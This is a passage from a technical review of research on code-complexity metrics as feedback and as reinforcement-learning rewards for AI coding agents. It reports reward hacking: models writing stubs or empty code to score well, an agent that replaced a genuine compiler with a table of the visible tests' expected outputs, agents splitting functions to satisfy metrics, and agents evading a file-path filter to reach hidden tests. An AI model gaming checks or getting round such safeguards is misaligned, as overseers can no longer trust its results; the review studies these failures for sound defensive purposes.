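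Orlanski and colleagues also measured verbosity, the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. They tested 15 models. Erosion rose during 77% of runs and verbosity during 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7. In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7's `main` function grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight checkpoints. It had a near-identical pair of branches for each of seven command-line options and no helper function.

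Agents also did worse on later checkpoints, which cost 2.2 times as much as the first. Erosion may be part of the reason, but later checkpoints also involve bigger programs and more requirements, and the benchmark can't separate these effects.

Average erosion in 473 human-written Python repositories was 0.34, half the agents' 0.68. Popularity made little difference, with averages of 0.33 for hobby projects and 0.37 for the most popular ones. Erosion also grew about five times faster in the agents' code. That comparison is rougher, because the agents' programs were small and new, and one large function shifts the index more in a small program.

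Stronger models do better. Across the thirteen models that Kadam tested, success on repository tasks had a correlation of −0.97 with erosion on SlopCodeBench.

Instructions help too, up to a point. Orlanski and colleagues gave three models a prompt that listed verbose and over-engineered patterns to avoid:

| Model | Erosion, plain prompt | Erosion, quality prompt | Checkpoints solved, plain | Checkpoints solved, quality |
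|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 0.64 | 0.42 | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 10.7% | 9.2% |
| GPT 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 14.8% | 9.2% |

The quality prompt lowered erosion from the first checkpoint on, but the code generally still got worse as the program grew. Only GPT 5.4's code improved from start to finish. GPT 5.5 solved about 11 fewer of the 196 checkpoints with the prompt than without it.

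In *Your Wish Is My Commit*, Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) had a simulated developer ask agents ten times in a row to refactor code that was already in good shape, without showing them any metrics. Across 3,000 requests, the agents left the code unchanged only 454 times. Cognitive complexity and code smells dropped sharply after the first request and then leveled off, while coupling between objects (CBO) kept rising. The simulated developer was deliberately unreasonable, but the result suggests that agents need some sign of when to stop, which a metric with a fixed limit could provide.

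### A complexity report after every change

Chapados and colleagues tested such a limit in November 2026. Whenever an agent changed code, their tool measured the functions it had touched and added a short message to its context. They compared five versions of the message:

| Version | Message after each change |
|---|---|
| No feedback | None |
| Reminder | General advice on readable and testable code |
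| Complexity | The advice, plus a list of changed functions with a complexity above 6 |
| Coverage | The advice, plus a list of changed functions with lines that the agent's own tests don't run |
| Both | The advice and both lists |

The reminder works like a placebo, separating the effect of the measurements from the effect of repeatedly telling an agent to write good code.

The advice is to use early returns, clearly named helper functions and lookup tables. It also warns "Do not create arbitrary one-line wrappers" and puts correctness first. Every agent that saw a complexity score therefore also saw instructions not to game it. A numerical reward in training comes with no such instructions unless the trainer adds them.

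The experiment tested four models on three benchmarks each. GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash have open weights, while GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 are proprietary. In Commit0, agents rebuilt 25 Python libraries from their specifications. In SlopCodeBench, they worked on 35 of the problems. In SWE-EVO, they worked on 35 updates, each taking one of six existing projects to its next release.

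The complexity report lowered erosion for every model on Commit0 and SlopCodeBench, compared with the reminder alone:

| Model | Commit0, reminder | Change with complexity report | SlopCodeBench, reminder | Change with complexity report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.251 | −0.123 | 0.430 | −0.428 |
| GLM | 0.231 | −0.120 | 0.530 | −0.529 |
| Haiku | 0.122 | −0.070 | 0.046 | −0.045 |
| Luna | 0.311 | −0.266 | 0.696 | −0.692 |

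On SlopCodeBench, showing agents the report of measurements removed nearly all erosion and kept it at or below 0.022 at every checkpoint. In the original benchmark, erosion grew steadily even with a quality prompt. On SWE-EVO, where most of the final code already existed, erosion fell by only 0.003 to 0.011 from an average of 0.33, a statistically significant change for two of the four models.

On SlopCodeBench, the reminder alone cut Haiku's erosion by 0.383, and adding the complexity report cut it by only another 0.045. Without the reminder group, the whole reduction would have appeared to come from the report. For Luna, the reminder alone cut erosion by only 0.133, and the report accounted for most of the reduction.

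The fall in erosion is mainly evidence that agents follow the report. The report's limit of 6 is stricter than the erosion index's threshold of 10, so an agent that keeps every function within the limit has an erosion of 0 by definition. On SlopCodeBench, 94% to 97% of the flagged functions ended up within the limit. Chapados and colleagues did not test a version of the report that stated the limit without measuring the code, so knowing the limit might have been enough to reduce erosion.

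An erosion of 0.02 is also far below the human average of 0.34. Studies of ordinary human code are therefore a weaker guide to programs with erosion this low, which is the concern behind extremal Goodhart.

Improving one measure did not automatically improve the other. On SlopCodeBench, coverage reports alone raised erosion by about 0.06 on average.

### Results on hidden tests

Chapados and colleagues found no detectable gain in hidden tests passed when agents had the complexity report. A gain would be expected if simpler code helped agents avoid mistakes. Averaged over the models, the share of hidden tests passed was 1.0 percentage point higher with the report on Commit0 (95% interval −2.0 to 4.0) and 0.3 points higher on SlopCodeBench (95% interval −1.2 to 1.8). These averages rule out a large effect in either direction on the two benchmarks, but the results for single models are much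 less precise.

Showing agents both reports may have slightly lowered their performance on SlopCodeBench. On a simple average, they did 1.7 points worse than the reminder group, with an interval that just included zero. But in a statistical model fitted to all four models' test results, their odds of passing a test were 0.82 times the reminder group's, with an interval of 0.70 to 0.96. Counting missing results as failures made the difference larger. Neither report visibly lowered performance by itself, so it is not clear that the complexity report caused the drop. Agents may have used too much of their fixed token budget responding to both reports. On SWE-EVO, the share of tasks fully solved was 3.2 points higher for agents with both reports than for agents with only the reminder. With this many comparisons, chance could explain a few significant results in each direction.

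Hidden tests are useful as a held-out measure only if the agent can't reach them, and keeping them hidden took some effort. On Commit0, the researchers first relied on a filter that blocked certain words in file paths, but agents routinely got around it by assembling the paths from pieces. The researchers excluded 36 runs that had reached hidden material or finished library code. On the other two benchmarks, operating-system-level isolation blocked every attempt.

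The complexity report adds little overhead. In the DeepSeek and GLM runs, feedback messages made up about 1% of the tokens or less, and the tool had to re-analyze only the files that had changed. Measuring coverage can add much more because it requires rerunning the agent's tests. On SlopCodeBench, the reruns added 33% to 44% to the time the models took.

### Did the agents simplify the code or just split it?

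To see how much of the improvement came from splitting functions, Chapados and colleagues used the inlining check described earlier, which treats every function with only one caller as part of that caller. They applied it to both groups of programs and counted all the branches. The table compares the complexity report with the reminder alone.

| Benchmark | Model | Change in erosion | Change after inlining | Change in branches |
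|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | DeepSeek | −0.134 | −0.023 | +1% |
| | GLM | −0.124 | −0.029 | 0% |
| | Haiku | −0.065 | −0.011 | +4% |
| | Luna | −0.268 | −0.075 | −16% |
| SlopCodeBench | DeepSeek | −0.424 | −0.044 | −16% |
| | GLM | −0.527 | −0.076 | −16% |
| | Haiku | −0.043 | −0.029 | −4% |
| | Luna | −0.692 | −0.063 | −14% |

Across the complexity report and the combined version, 3% to 46% of the difference on Commit0 remained after inlining. On SlopCodeBench, 8% to 18% remained for every model except Haiku, which had little erosion to begin with.

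Most of the improvement therefore depends on where the agents drew the boundaries between functions. On Commit0, DeepSeek and GLM wrote programs with about as many branches as before, but split them into smaller functions. This doesn't show that the agents gamed the metric, because inlining also undoes every sensible split.

The SlopCodeBench programs lost branches, though some of that logic may have moved into lookup tables, which the advice recommended and which a branch count misses. But the programs also got 3% to 7% shorter, and the verbosity score, which the agents never saw, improved for DeepSeek, GLM and Luna. Moving logic into tables would not normally make a program both shorter and less repetitive, so at least part of the reduction in complexity was probably real.

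To judge the splits, the researchers read the code behind the 20 largest reductions in the DeepSeek and GLM runs. In 17 of them, the agent had divided the code into named concepts that someone could test separately. This is the best evidence that agents given a complexity limit don't just split functions wherever convenient.

The review covers only 20 cases, though, and Chapados and colleagues call it illustrative. Even if the cases were a random sample, 17 successes would be compatible with a true rate from 62% to 97%, and they were not random. The largest reductions tend to come from the largest functions, which often do several separate jobs and can be divided in obvious places. A function with a complexity of 7 that only has to lose one point offers less choice of where to divide it, so arbitrary cuts may be more common there.

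Neither check tests whether the code became easier to change, and the earlier results give little reason to assume that it did. Patel and colleagues found that static maintainability metrics in general, including cyclomatic complexity, did not explain which later tasks agents failed. Trivedi and Schmitt's agents saved no tokens where the cleanup had broken up a single complex method or class. Chapados and colleagues predict that the benefits will appear in much larger programs over long series of changes, and propose a benchmark to test this prediction.

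### Code Health feedback on 24,620 files

Code Health, CodeScene's combined score, takes into account complexity and other problems in code. *From Cosmetic to Structural* (Hagatulah, Borg and Söderberg, 2026) tested whether seeing the score and its list of code smells makes an agent better at refactoring. The study used 24,620 single-file solutions to programming contest problems in C++, Java and Python. An agent running the open model Qwen3-Coder-30B refactored every file twice, once on its own judgment and once with CodeScene's analysis available as a tool. It did not have the tests either time.

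A refactoring counted as effective if the new code compiled, passed all the tests and had a higher Code Health score.

| Share of files | C++, without → with | Java, without → with | Python, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 62.1% → 59.8% | 77.2% → 68.6% | 82.4% → 78.7% |
| Raised Code Health | 30.6% → 69.6% | 46.9% → 81.8% | 43.0% → 77.2% |
| Effective refactoring | 17.6% → 42.8% | 33.6% → 54.8% | 34.4% → 60.3% |

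With feedback, the share of effective refactorings rose by 21 to 26 percentage points, but pass rates fell by 2.3 to 8.6 points. Tool crashes explain the drop in C++. In 575 of the 9,825 C++ files, the connection to CodeScene's tool crashed before the agent had finished any refactoring, and these files were counted as failures. Excluding them, the pass rate with feedback would be about 63.5%, slightly above the rate without it, though the comparison isn't exact because crashes were more common on long files. In Java, such crashes affected fewer than 1% of files, and excluding them leaves most of the 8.6-point drop.

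With feedback, the agent's scores changed, and so did the kinds of edits it made. Without feedback, 41% of its edits to Java files renamed a variable, while with feedback, 45% extracted a method. It made fewer edits overall with feedback, but the number of extracted methods roughly tripled, from about 11,100 to 34,900. Extracting a method can improve a program's structure, which renaming cannot, but it is riskier because the agent has to pass the right data between the new method and the code that calls it.

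The smells in the Java files show what the extra splitting did:

| Smell in Java | Before | After, without feedback | After, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method of 70 lines or more | 2,018 | 925 | 78 |
| Method with a complexity of 9 or more | 11,414 | 10,462 | 5,876 |
| Method with more than four arguments | 1,080 | 2,823 | 4,825 |
| Too many simple values passed around | 2,274 | 3,398 | 6,078 |

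Methods with more than four arguments became over four times as common. This is expected when an agent cuts a long method into pieces that share many variables, like `bill` and `bill_2` in the earlier example. Nearly half of the increase also occurred without feedback, so the agent already tended to split code this way, and feedback made it do so more often.

Code Health penalizes long argument lists, but the scores still rose because the agent gained more from removing long and complex methods than it lost from adding arguments. This trade is visible in the list of separate smells but not in the combined score. A developer who cares more about clean interfaces than short methods might reject many of the refactorings that the study counts as effective.

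The study also used Code Health both to guide the agent and to measure its success. One author works for CodeScene, whose published evidence linking the score to defects does not control for file length. The results are good evidence that an agent can raise the score without breaking the code, but much weaker evidence that the code became more maintainable.

Feedback helped most on code that was already in fairly good condition. The agent produced fewer effective refactorings with feedback than without it when a file's starting score was below about 4.9 in C++, 5.9 in Java or 7.1 in Python. It still raised the score in those files but broke the program more often. Few files started that low, and the thresholds would probably change with a stronger model or one that could run the tests.

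In a few sessions that the researchers read, the agent chose to stop optimizing. In one, it tried three times to remove a smell from a method that performs a depth-first search, then stopped because it judged the structure natural for that algorithm. Reinforcement learning would give a higher reward to an attempt that removed the smell, as long as the tests passed.

### Feedback compared with extra attempts

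An agent that responds to feedback uses more computation than one that answers once. In Hagatulah and colleagues' experiment, feedback raised token use by a factor of three to five. A developer could instead use those tokens for several independent attempts and keep the best one.

Kadam made this comparison in October 2026, with a budget of four model calls per task. Best-of-four sampling generates four programs, discards those that fail the public tests and keeps the one with the fewest analyzer warnings, weighted by severity. The analyzer loop generates one program, then shows the model up to three warnings per round and keeps a revision only if it passes the public tests and reduces the number of warnings. The analyzers check for style problems, likely errors and security faults. They don't give the model a complexity score, so the results apply only indirectly to complexity feedback.

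The table shows the results on maintainability tasks. The judge is Claude Opus 5.5, a language model that rates readability and maintainability from 1 to 5.

| Model | Method | Warnings per 1,000 lines | Cognitive complexity | Judge's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | One attempt | 21.4 | 7.7 | 4.30 |
| | Best of four | 15.3 | 7.3 | 4.73 |
| | Analyzer loop | 7.8 | 7.8 | 4.53 |
| gpt-oss-120b | One attempt | 29.2 | 10.7 | 3.55 |
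| | Best of four | 21.8 | 10.4 | 3.92 |
| | Analyzer loop | 11.3 | 9.8 | 3.75 |
| Gemma 4 31B | One attempt | 26.5 | 9.8 | 3.74 |
| | Best of four | 19.2 | 8.9 | 4.48 |
| | Analyzer loop | 10.2 | 9.0 | 3.94 |
| Gemma 4 26B | One attempt | 28.9 | 9.7 | 3.96 |
| | Best of four | 20.7 | 9.9 | 4.27 |
| | Analyzer loop | 10.8 | 9.4 | 3.84 |

The loop left about half as many warnings as best-of-four sampling on every model. But the warning count included reports from the same analyzers that had guided the loop. On measures that did not use those reports, the loop had no consistent advantage. Cognitive complexity was significantly better on one model, worse on another and about the same on the other two. There was no significant difference in tests of whether the code both worked and was secure.

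The judge rated the loop's code lower than the sampled code on all four models, though higher than a single attempt on three. A second judge from a different company agreed on three of the four. Human raters saw less of a difference, scoring the loop's code 0.14 points lower on average on the same scale, which is within the margin of error. The evidence that the loop's code is worse than the sampled code therefore comes mostly from language-model judges.

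Both methods use the same analyzers, so the contrast fits the account of causal Goodhart given earlier. Sampling chooses among programs that the model wrote without seeing the warnings. In the loop, the model rewrites a program until the warnings go away, which encourages edits that only remove warnings. The comparison also slightly favors sampling, because the loop often stopped before using its whole budget.

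The loop's effect on correctness depended on the test. On HumanEval+, an older set of small programming problems that the models had probably seen in training, the pass rate was 7.9 percentage points lower with the loop than with sampling for both Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B. On contest problems published after the models' training, the two methods' pass rates did not differ significantly. On a set of repository tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 66% with the loop and 75% with a single attempt.

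Hagatulah and colleagues did not compare feedback with extra attempts, but their figures allow a rough comparison. In C++, one attempt without feedback was effective 17.6% of the time, and a run with feedback cost about as much as five such attempts. If the attempts were independent, at least one of the five would be effective for about 62% of files (1 − 0.824⁵), compared with 42.8% for the run with feedback. The real figure would be lower because some files are hard on every attempt. Picking out the effective version would also require the tests that the agent didn't have.

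## Metrics as rewards in reinforcement learning

Using a metric as a reward optimizes it more strongly than showing it to an agent does, so any gap between the metric and the desired quality can do more damage.

Researchers proposed such rewards before today's coding agents existed. In *Towards Trustworthy AI Software Development Assistance*, Maninger, Narasimhan and Mezini (2024) suggested using static analyzers as critics that reward a model for each piece of code it writes. They had no results yet, and they assumed that different quality goals would rarely conflict. That assumption looks optimistic given how often cohesion metrics disagreed in the refactoring experiments. *Reinforcement Learning from Automatic Feedback for High-Quality Unit Test Generation* describes an early use of static quality metrics as a reward, but only for generated tests. Direct evidence on ordinary code dates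 from 2025 and 2026.

### How GRPO turns scores into training

Most of these experiments use group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used form of the group comparison described at the start. It measures each attempt's reward r against the rewards of its whole group:

A = (r − the group's mean reward) / (the standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training then makes the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage A more likely and those in attempts with a negative one less likely.

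To keep the model from changing too quickly, clipping limits how far one update can change a token's probability, and a separate penalty grows as the model drifts from a reference copy of itself. An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), also uses clipping, but it trains a second model to predict the expected reward instead of using the group's mean reward.

In GRPO, only differences in reward within a group of attempts matter, so adding the same amount to every attempt's reward changes nothing. To predict what behavior a reward will reinforce, a trainer has to ask which of several plausible attempts would score highest.

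### A quality score worth half the reward

*Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO* (Robeyns and Aitchison, 2025) is the closest thing to a direct test of a classic metric. Robeyns and Aitchison combined existing analyzers with their own to produce a single quality score for Python code. Excessive cyclomatic complexity lowers the score, but so do many other problems, including unused code, missing type annotations, missing docstrings (short descriptions at the top of a function), weak cryptography and loops that never end.

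Each finding has a weight, from 0.5 for a mere remark through 1 for low, 2.5 for medium and 5 for high severity to 10 for a critical fault. If W is the sum of these weights, the reward is

r = 0.2 × format + 0.3 × tests + 0.5 / (1 + W)

where format is 1 for a single well-formed block of code and tests is the share of tests passed.

Robeyns and Aitchison found the problems in standard benchmarks too simple to separate good code from bad, so they had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write new ones, with flawed starter code for a model to improve. They trained three small models on 200 of these problems and compared each with a control trained with GRPO but without the quality term.

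| Model | Quality score, control → quality reward | Tests passed, control → quality reward |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.766 → 0.878 | 0.567 → 0.690 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.859 → 0.894 | 0.601 → 0.609 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.791 → 0.864 | 0.305 → 0.217 |

All three models improved on the score they were trained on. OLMo lost more than a quarter of its already low pass rate, although the paper concludes that correctness did not suffer. OLMo's reward still rose, because the lower pass rate reduced it by 0.3 × 0.088 = 0.026 while the higher quality score added 0.5 × 0.073 = 0.037.

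The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of cyclomatic complexity, because the quality term always included other measures. Complexity probably contributed little, since the analyzers report it only when it is excessive, and short solutions seldom have excessive complexity. In one published pair of programs, the control's version and the quality-trained version both have a complexity of 8 by McCabe's counting rules. The quality-trained version has type annotations and comments that the other lacks, but it also has an unused import.

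This reward also depends indirectly on code size. W adds up findings without dividing by the number of lines, so a longer program has more chances to lose points. The models trained for quality did write shorter code on average, so some of the improvement in the score may come from shorter programs rather than fewer findings per line.

### What blinded raters can judge

To check for reward hacking, Robeyns and Aitchison showed people pairs of solutions from the two Qwen models, unlabeled and in random order, and asked which they thought was of higher quality. The raters chose the quality-trained model's code in 78.6% of 159 comparisons (95% interval 71.6% to 84.3%). The published ratings cover only Qwen, though OLMo would have been the more interesting case because its correctness fell.

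Blinding rules out a bias toward one of the models, and a preference this strong makes it unlikely that Qwen earned its reward mainly with empty or mangled programs. So the score rewards some of what readers like.

It is much weaker evidence about maintainability. The raters didn't have to change the code, and a program that fits on one screen lacks most of what makes maintenance hard, such as having to trace a call through nine classes or guess which module holds a rule. Raters can see type annotations and a lack of clutter at a glance, and can reward them without understanding the program.

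The raters may also have been responding to correctness. The paper warns that some of its example programs contain bugs, and the quality-trained Qwen passed more tests than its control. In one published pair of programs, the task involves counting the out-of-order pairs of numbers in a list. The control's program sorts the list first, so it always counts zero. The quality-trained program counts correctly, but it also calculates a cryptographic hash of the list and never uses it. A rater would have good reason to prefer the second program because it counts correctly, even if it were no easier to maintain.

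### When a stub outscores a working program

The formula has a loophole. Suppose one attempt is a stub, a placeholder that returns a fixed or trivial answer. It fails every test, but the analyzers find nothing wrong with it. Its reward is

0.2 + 0 + 0.5 / 1 = 0.70

A second attempt passes every test and has one finding of medium severity, so W = 2.5. Its reward is

0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 / 3.5 ≈ 0.64

The stub receives the higher reward. The two rewards are equal when 0.5 + 0.5 / (1 + W) = 0.7, which gives W = 1.5. A fully correct program with one low-severity finding and one remark receives the same reward as a clean program that does nothing useful, and a correct program with a higher W receives less.

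However, a stub such as a bare `return 0` would probably lose points, because the analyzers also flag missing docstrings and unused names. A single low-severity finding lowers the stub's reward to 0.45, while every correct program gets more than 0.50 however messy it is. With a single remark, the stub gets 0.53 and beats a correct program only if that program's W is above 14. The loophole therefore matters mainly if a model has learned to write stubs that the analyzers don't flag, and the reported averages don't show whether OLMo did.

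The quality term, 0.5 / (1 + W), strongly favors code with no findings. Removing the only medium finding from a program adds 0.36 to the reward, more than the 0.30 for passing all the tests, while removing one of twenty medium findings adds about 0.0005. Code the size of a real repository could plausibly have twenty findings, and the quality term would then hardly distinguish one attempt from another. GRPO's division by the standard deviation can still magnify such small differences, as with the tie-breaking rewards described earlier.

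### Paying for quality only after the tests pass

An obvious fix is to gate the quality term, so that it is zero for any attempt that fails a test. The table shows both versions of the reward for the same made-up group of four attempts.

| Attempt | W | Plain reward | Advantage | Gated reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean stub, fails every test | 0 | 0.70 | +0.98 | 0.20 | −0.99 |
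| Passes, one medium finding | 2.5 | 0.64 | +0.56 | 0.64 | +1.14 |
| Passes, one high finding | 5 | 0.58 | +0.12 | 0.58 | +0.85 |
| Fails every test, one medium finding | 2.5 | 0.34 | −1.65 | 0.20 | −0.99 |

Without the gate, training favors the stub most strongly. The gate lowers the stub's reward to that of any other failing program, so training favors the cleaner of the two working programs instead.

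A gate doesn't prevent arbitrary splitting of functions. Suppose the analyzers report a medium finding for the function with a complexity of 18 from the earlier example, and the program has no other faults, so its reward is 0.64. Cutting the function into `bill`, `bill_2`, `bill_3` and `bill_4` wherever the limit happens to fall removes the finding and raises the reward to 1.00, as long as the pieces don't trigger new findings. Both versions pass the tests and so get through the gate, and the arbitrary cut receives the same reward as a careful division into named steps. Deleting an error check that no test covers also gets through the gate.

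The best evidence on gates comes from rewards for speed. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 7B for 10,000 steps on competitive programming problems. They tried several rewards that combined correctness and running time. The table gives results for one of their speed measures, which ranks each program against human solutions.

| Reward | Correct | Correct and in the faster half of human solutions |
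|---|---|---|
| Correctness only, with the improved tests | 46.9% | 20.6% |
| Correctness plus speed, added together | 35.8% | 25.4% |
| Correctness first, then a bonus for speed | 47.6% | 29.8% |
| Paid only if both correct and fast | 46.2% | 31.3% |
| Speed only | 0% | 0% |

Adding the correctness and speed scores lowered correctness by eleven percentage points, because fast programs with wrong answers still received part of the reward. Counting speed only for correct programs avoided that drop and also produced more fast programs. Rewarding speed alone left the model unable to solve the problems.

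Developers have already used such a gate in a released model. *Nanbeige4.1-3B* (Nanbeige LLM Lab, 2026) describes two stages of training on code. The first rewards the share of tests passed. The second adds a bonus for time complexity, meaning how fast the running time grows with the size of the input, which is unrelated to cyclomatic complexity:

- If any test fails, R = format + correctness.
- If every test passes, R = format + correctness + time.

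This order makes sense because a gated bonus gives the model nothing to learn from on problems where no attempt passes the gate. In the second stage, the time reward rose substantially and correctness kept improving slightly.

These results also support gating a complexity reward on correctness, but they apply only in part. Users want speed for its own sake, whereas low cyclomatic complexity is a proxy for other qualities. A gate ensures that the program works, but a working program with low complexity can still lack those qualities.

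### Type checks as a maintainability reward

In *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) present REAL, a method that averages two rewards, one for the share of tests passed and one for code quality. The quality reward is 1 if an analyzer finds no problem and 0 otherwise. They trained with PPO rather than GRPO.

Early experiments on a security dataset used the quality reward alone and produced an extreme case of the stub problem. The model learned to write empty code and comments, which contain no security flaws.

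Yao and colleagues later ran the comparison systematically. For maintainability, they trained three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder on 2,038 programming problems and tested them on 519 others. The table shows results for the smallest and largest models.

| Model | Reward | Passes the tests | Passes the quality check | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | None (untrained) | 19.7% | 21.8% | 5.0% |
| | Tests only | 25.0% | 17.3% | 7.5% |
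| | Quality only | 4.4% | 99.8% | 4.4% |
| | Both | 30.6% | 95.6% | 29.1% |
| 7B | None (untrained) | 59.0% | 15.8% | 10.8% |
| | Tests only | 66.7% | 15.0% | 12.1% |
| | Quality only | 56.5% | 94.4% | 54.1% |
| | Both | 66.7% | 92.3% | 62.0% |

With the quality-only reward, the smallest model wrote 518 clean programs out of 519, but only 23 of them worked. The largest model lost almost no correctness under the same reward, likely because it could already solve most of the problems, and adding type annotations to a working program earns the same full reward as writing an empty program.

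Models trained with both rewards passed the quality check far more often than models trained with the test reward alone, and did no worse on the tests. Asking for maintainable code in the prompt had raised the 7B model's share of clean programs only from 15.8% to 23.1%.

This is good evidence that a combined reward can teach a model to satisfy an analyzer. It has little bearing on complexity, because the maintainability check is MyPy, a type checker. MyPy reports missing annotations and operations on the wrong kind of data, such as dividing a string by a number. A function with forty nested branches passes if its types are consistent. Yao and colleagues also evaluated the result with the same checker they used for the reward, so they have no held-out measure of maintainability.

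The binary reward may also have helped limit the damage. Once MyPy finds no errors, further edits earn no more reward, whereas a reward that rises with every branch removed would keep encouraging edits until the complexity score reached its minimum.

Their security results show that rewarding tests alone has risks too, because a quality that the reward leaves out can get much worse. On database tasks, the untrained 7B model wrote programs without a detected security flaw 88% of the time. After training on tests only, that rate fell to 6%, while the share of working programs rose from 65% to 87%. The type-check results show no comparable fall at 7B.

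### Rewards from general static analyzers

General analyzers check for more kinds of problems than a type checker does. Skopin and Kotelnikov (2026), in *Improving Small Language Models for Code Generation with Reinforcement Learning*, trained two models of about a billion parameters or fewer with penalties from Ruff, a static analyzer for Python. When the penalties were the whole reward, they could bias the models toward shorter programs, which had fewer findings but were not reliably more correct. Combining the penalties with tests reduced the problem. They recommend tracking output length as well as the pass rate during training.

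Length can also become a problem when the reward is more precise. In *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards*, Aghadavoodi Jolfaei, Maninger and colleagues (2026) penalized the specific tokens that caused each Ruff finding, instead of lowering the reward for the whole program. Training with these penalties, tests and several other signals raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's success on short Python problems from 46.0% to 65.3%. The researchers didn't test what the Ruff penalties contributed or whether the code became cleaner, and they list length bias in the rewards as a problem for future work.

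Their approach would suit some metrics better than others. An unused import sits on one line, so it's clear which tokens caused the problem. High complexity comes from all of a function's decision points together, so it can't be traced to any one of them.

Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, got a more surprising result. They trained four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO, using as the whole reward the score from Pylint, an analyzer that checks for likely errors, style problems and some signs of complexity. They compared this with rewarding the share of tests passed. Neither reward won on every model:

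| Model | HumanEval: untrained | Pylint reward | Test reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 88.4% | 85.4% | 91.5% |
| Seed-Coder | 84.8% | 85.4% | 84.8% |
| DiffuCoder | 65.2% | 67.7% | 59.1% |
| Dream-Coder | 70.1% | 73.8% | 68.3% |

HumanEval is a set of 164 short Python problems. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that static checking is a strong alternative to running tests and a more reliable default for three of the four models. Running tests also roughly doubled the training time for Qwen2.5-Coder and Seed-Coder.

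That conclusion needs more evidence. Seed-Coder's gain from the Pylint reward amounts to one additional problem out of 164, and Dream-Coder's to six. All the training runs used the same random seed, so the study doesn't show how much the results would vary with other seeds. It measured whether rewarding clean code makes programs more correct. It didn't measure whether the code became easier to maintain, and the authors point out that success on tests doesn't capture readability or maintainability.

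The Pylint reward, however, did not make these models collapse into writing stubs. Model size could be one reason, since the clearest collapses from quality-only rewards occurred in small models, but a 7B model also collapsed under the speed-only reward. Ouyang and colleagues also trained for at most 719 steps, compared with 10,000 in the speed experiments. Their reward was easier to satisfy with working code, because a working program can get a high Pylint score but is almost always slower than one that stops immediately.

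A complexity reward can resemble either of these cases, depending on its design. A working program can easily stay under a complexity limit of 10, so a reward for staying under it resembles the Pylint score. A reward that keeps rising as complexity falls resembles the speed reward, since a program with no branches gets the top score whether it works or not.

Studies that check only the rewarded quality would miss much of this. Kadam reviewed 628 studies of techniques for improving generated code and found that only 70 measured any quality other than the one they targeted. The review lists trivial code as one result of optimizing a single automated signal.

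### How gaming grows with optimization

These experiments used small models, short programs and modest training, whereas commercial agents work on much larger programs under much stronger optimization. The best evidence for that setting concerns tests rather than metrics, and most of it comes from agents that search for a high score while their weights stay fixed.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth et al., 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a reader for a data format to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features and revise their programs repeatedly to pass them. Hidden tests then combined the same features without adding requirements beyond the specification. The paper calls the difference between the two pass rates the reward hacking gap.

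All the models passed nearly all the visible tests. The gap grew with the size of the task. At the 90th percentile, among the worst tenth of runs, it rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. In the worst cases, the gap reached 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks above 25,000 lines.

More search did not remove the gap, and in several settings the worst cases got worse. In one run, an agent wrote a genuine C compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It later produced a 2,900-line table of the visible test programs and their expected outputs. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search procedure selected it because its visible score was higher.

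The classic metrics would have made that choice look even better. The fake compiler hashes its input and prints the stored answer from a table, so it has hardly any branches, and it is less than half as long as the genuine one. A reward that combined the share of visible tests passed with low complexity and small code size would have scored the fake higher on every term. A reward gated on passing every test would have given neither program any reward.

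However, the gap reflects more than gaming. Deliberate exploits were rare. Much more often, the agents wrote separate code for each feature, which failed when a test combined them. Zhao and colleagues count this as a milder form of reward hacking, but some of it may just reflect the difficulty of building large systems. Task length explained only about a fifth of the variation in the gap. When the researchers made the visible tests harder by combining features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on a database task but rose by 25 points on the C compiler.

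Training can make deliberate exploits more common. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark by Thaman, in which reinforcement learning after pretraining raised the rate of exploits from 0.6% to 13.9%. Neither study is about code metrics. But tests are harder to game than a branch count, because code must produce the right output for at least one input to pass a test, whereas an agent can lower the branch count of code that produces no correct output. If agents find ways around tests under strong optimization, a metric with many known loopholes is unlikely to do better.

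### Coupling and inheritance depth

Searches for studies of complexity and static-analysis rewards turned up no experiment that isolates coupling or inheritance depth as a reward. In the experiments above, cyclomatic complexity appears only as part of a broader score.

The training tasks partly explain the gap. Most ask for a single function or a short program, which may have at most one class and no inheritance hierarchy. A coupling reward would give every attempt at such a task the same score and so provide no training signal for GRPO. A real test would need tasks that involve many classes and let the agent decide how to divide the work among them.

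The trainer would also have to choose which tool's version of CBO to penalize and whether to reward a higher or a lower DIT, two questions the older studies did not settle.

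## Safer uses of metrics, and other signals to reward

Rewarding every reduction in complexity is the riskiest way to use the metric. A trainer can instead set a complexity limit, adjust for code size, penalize only increases, or leave the metric out of the reward and use it as a check. Other signals measure maintainability more directly but take more resources to collect. With any of these options, the trainer can still reward quality only when the code passes the tests.

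### A cap on complexity

With a cap of 10, the penalty for a function is

penalty = max(0, V(G) − 10)

With a limit of 10, a function with a complexity of 18 gets a penalty of 8 points, while functions with complexities of 10 and 3 get none. Once every function is within the limit, the agent gains nothing by breaking the program into fragments or writing an interpreter. If all eight attempts at a task are within the limit, none is penalized and only the tests affect training. McCabe also proposed using the metric as a limit.

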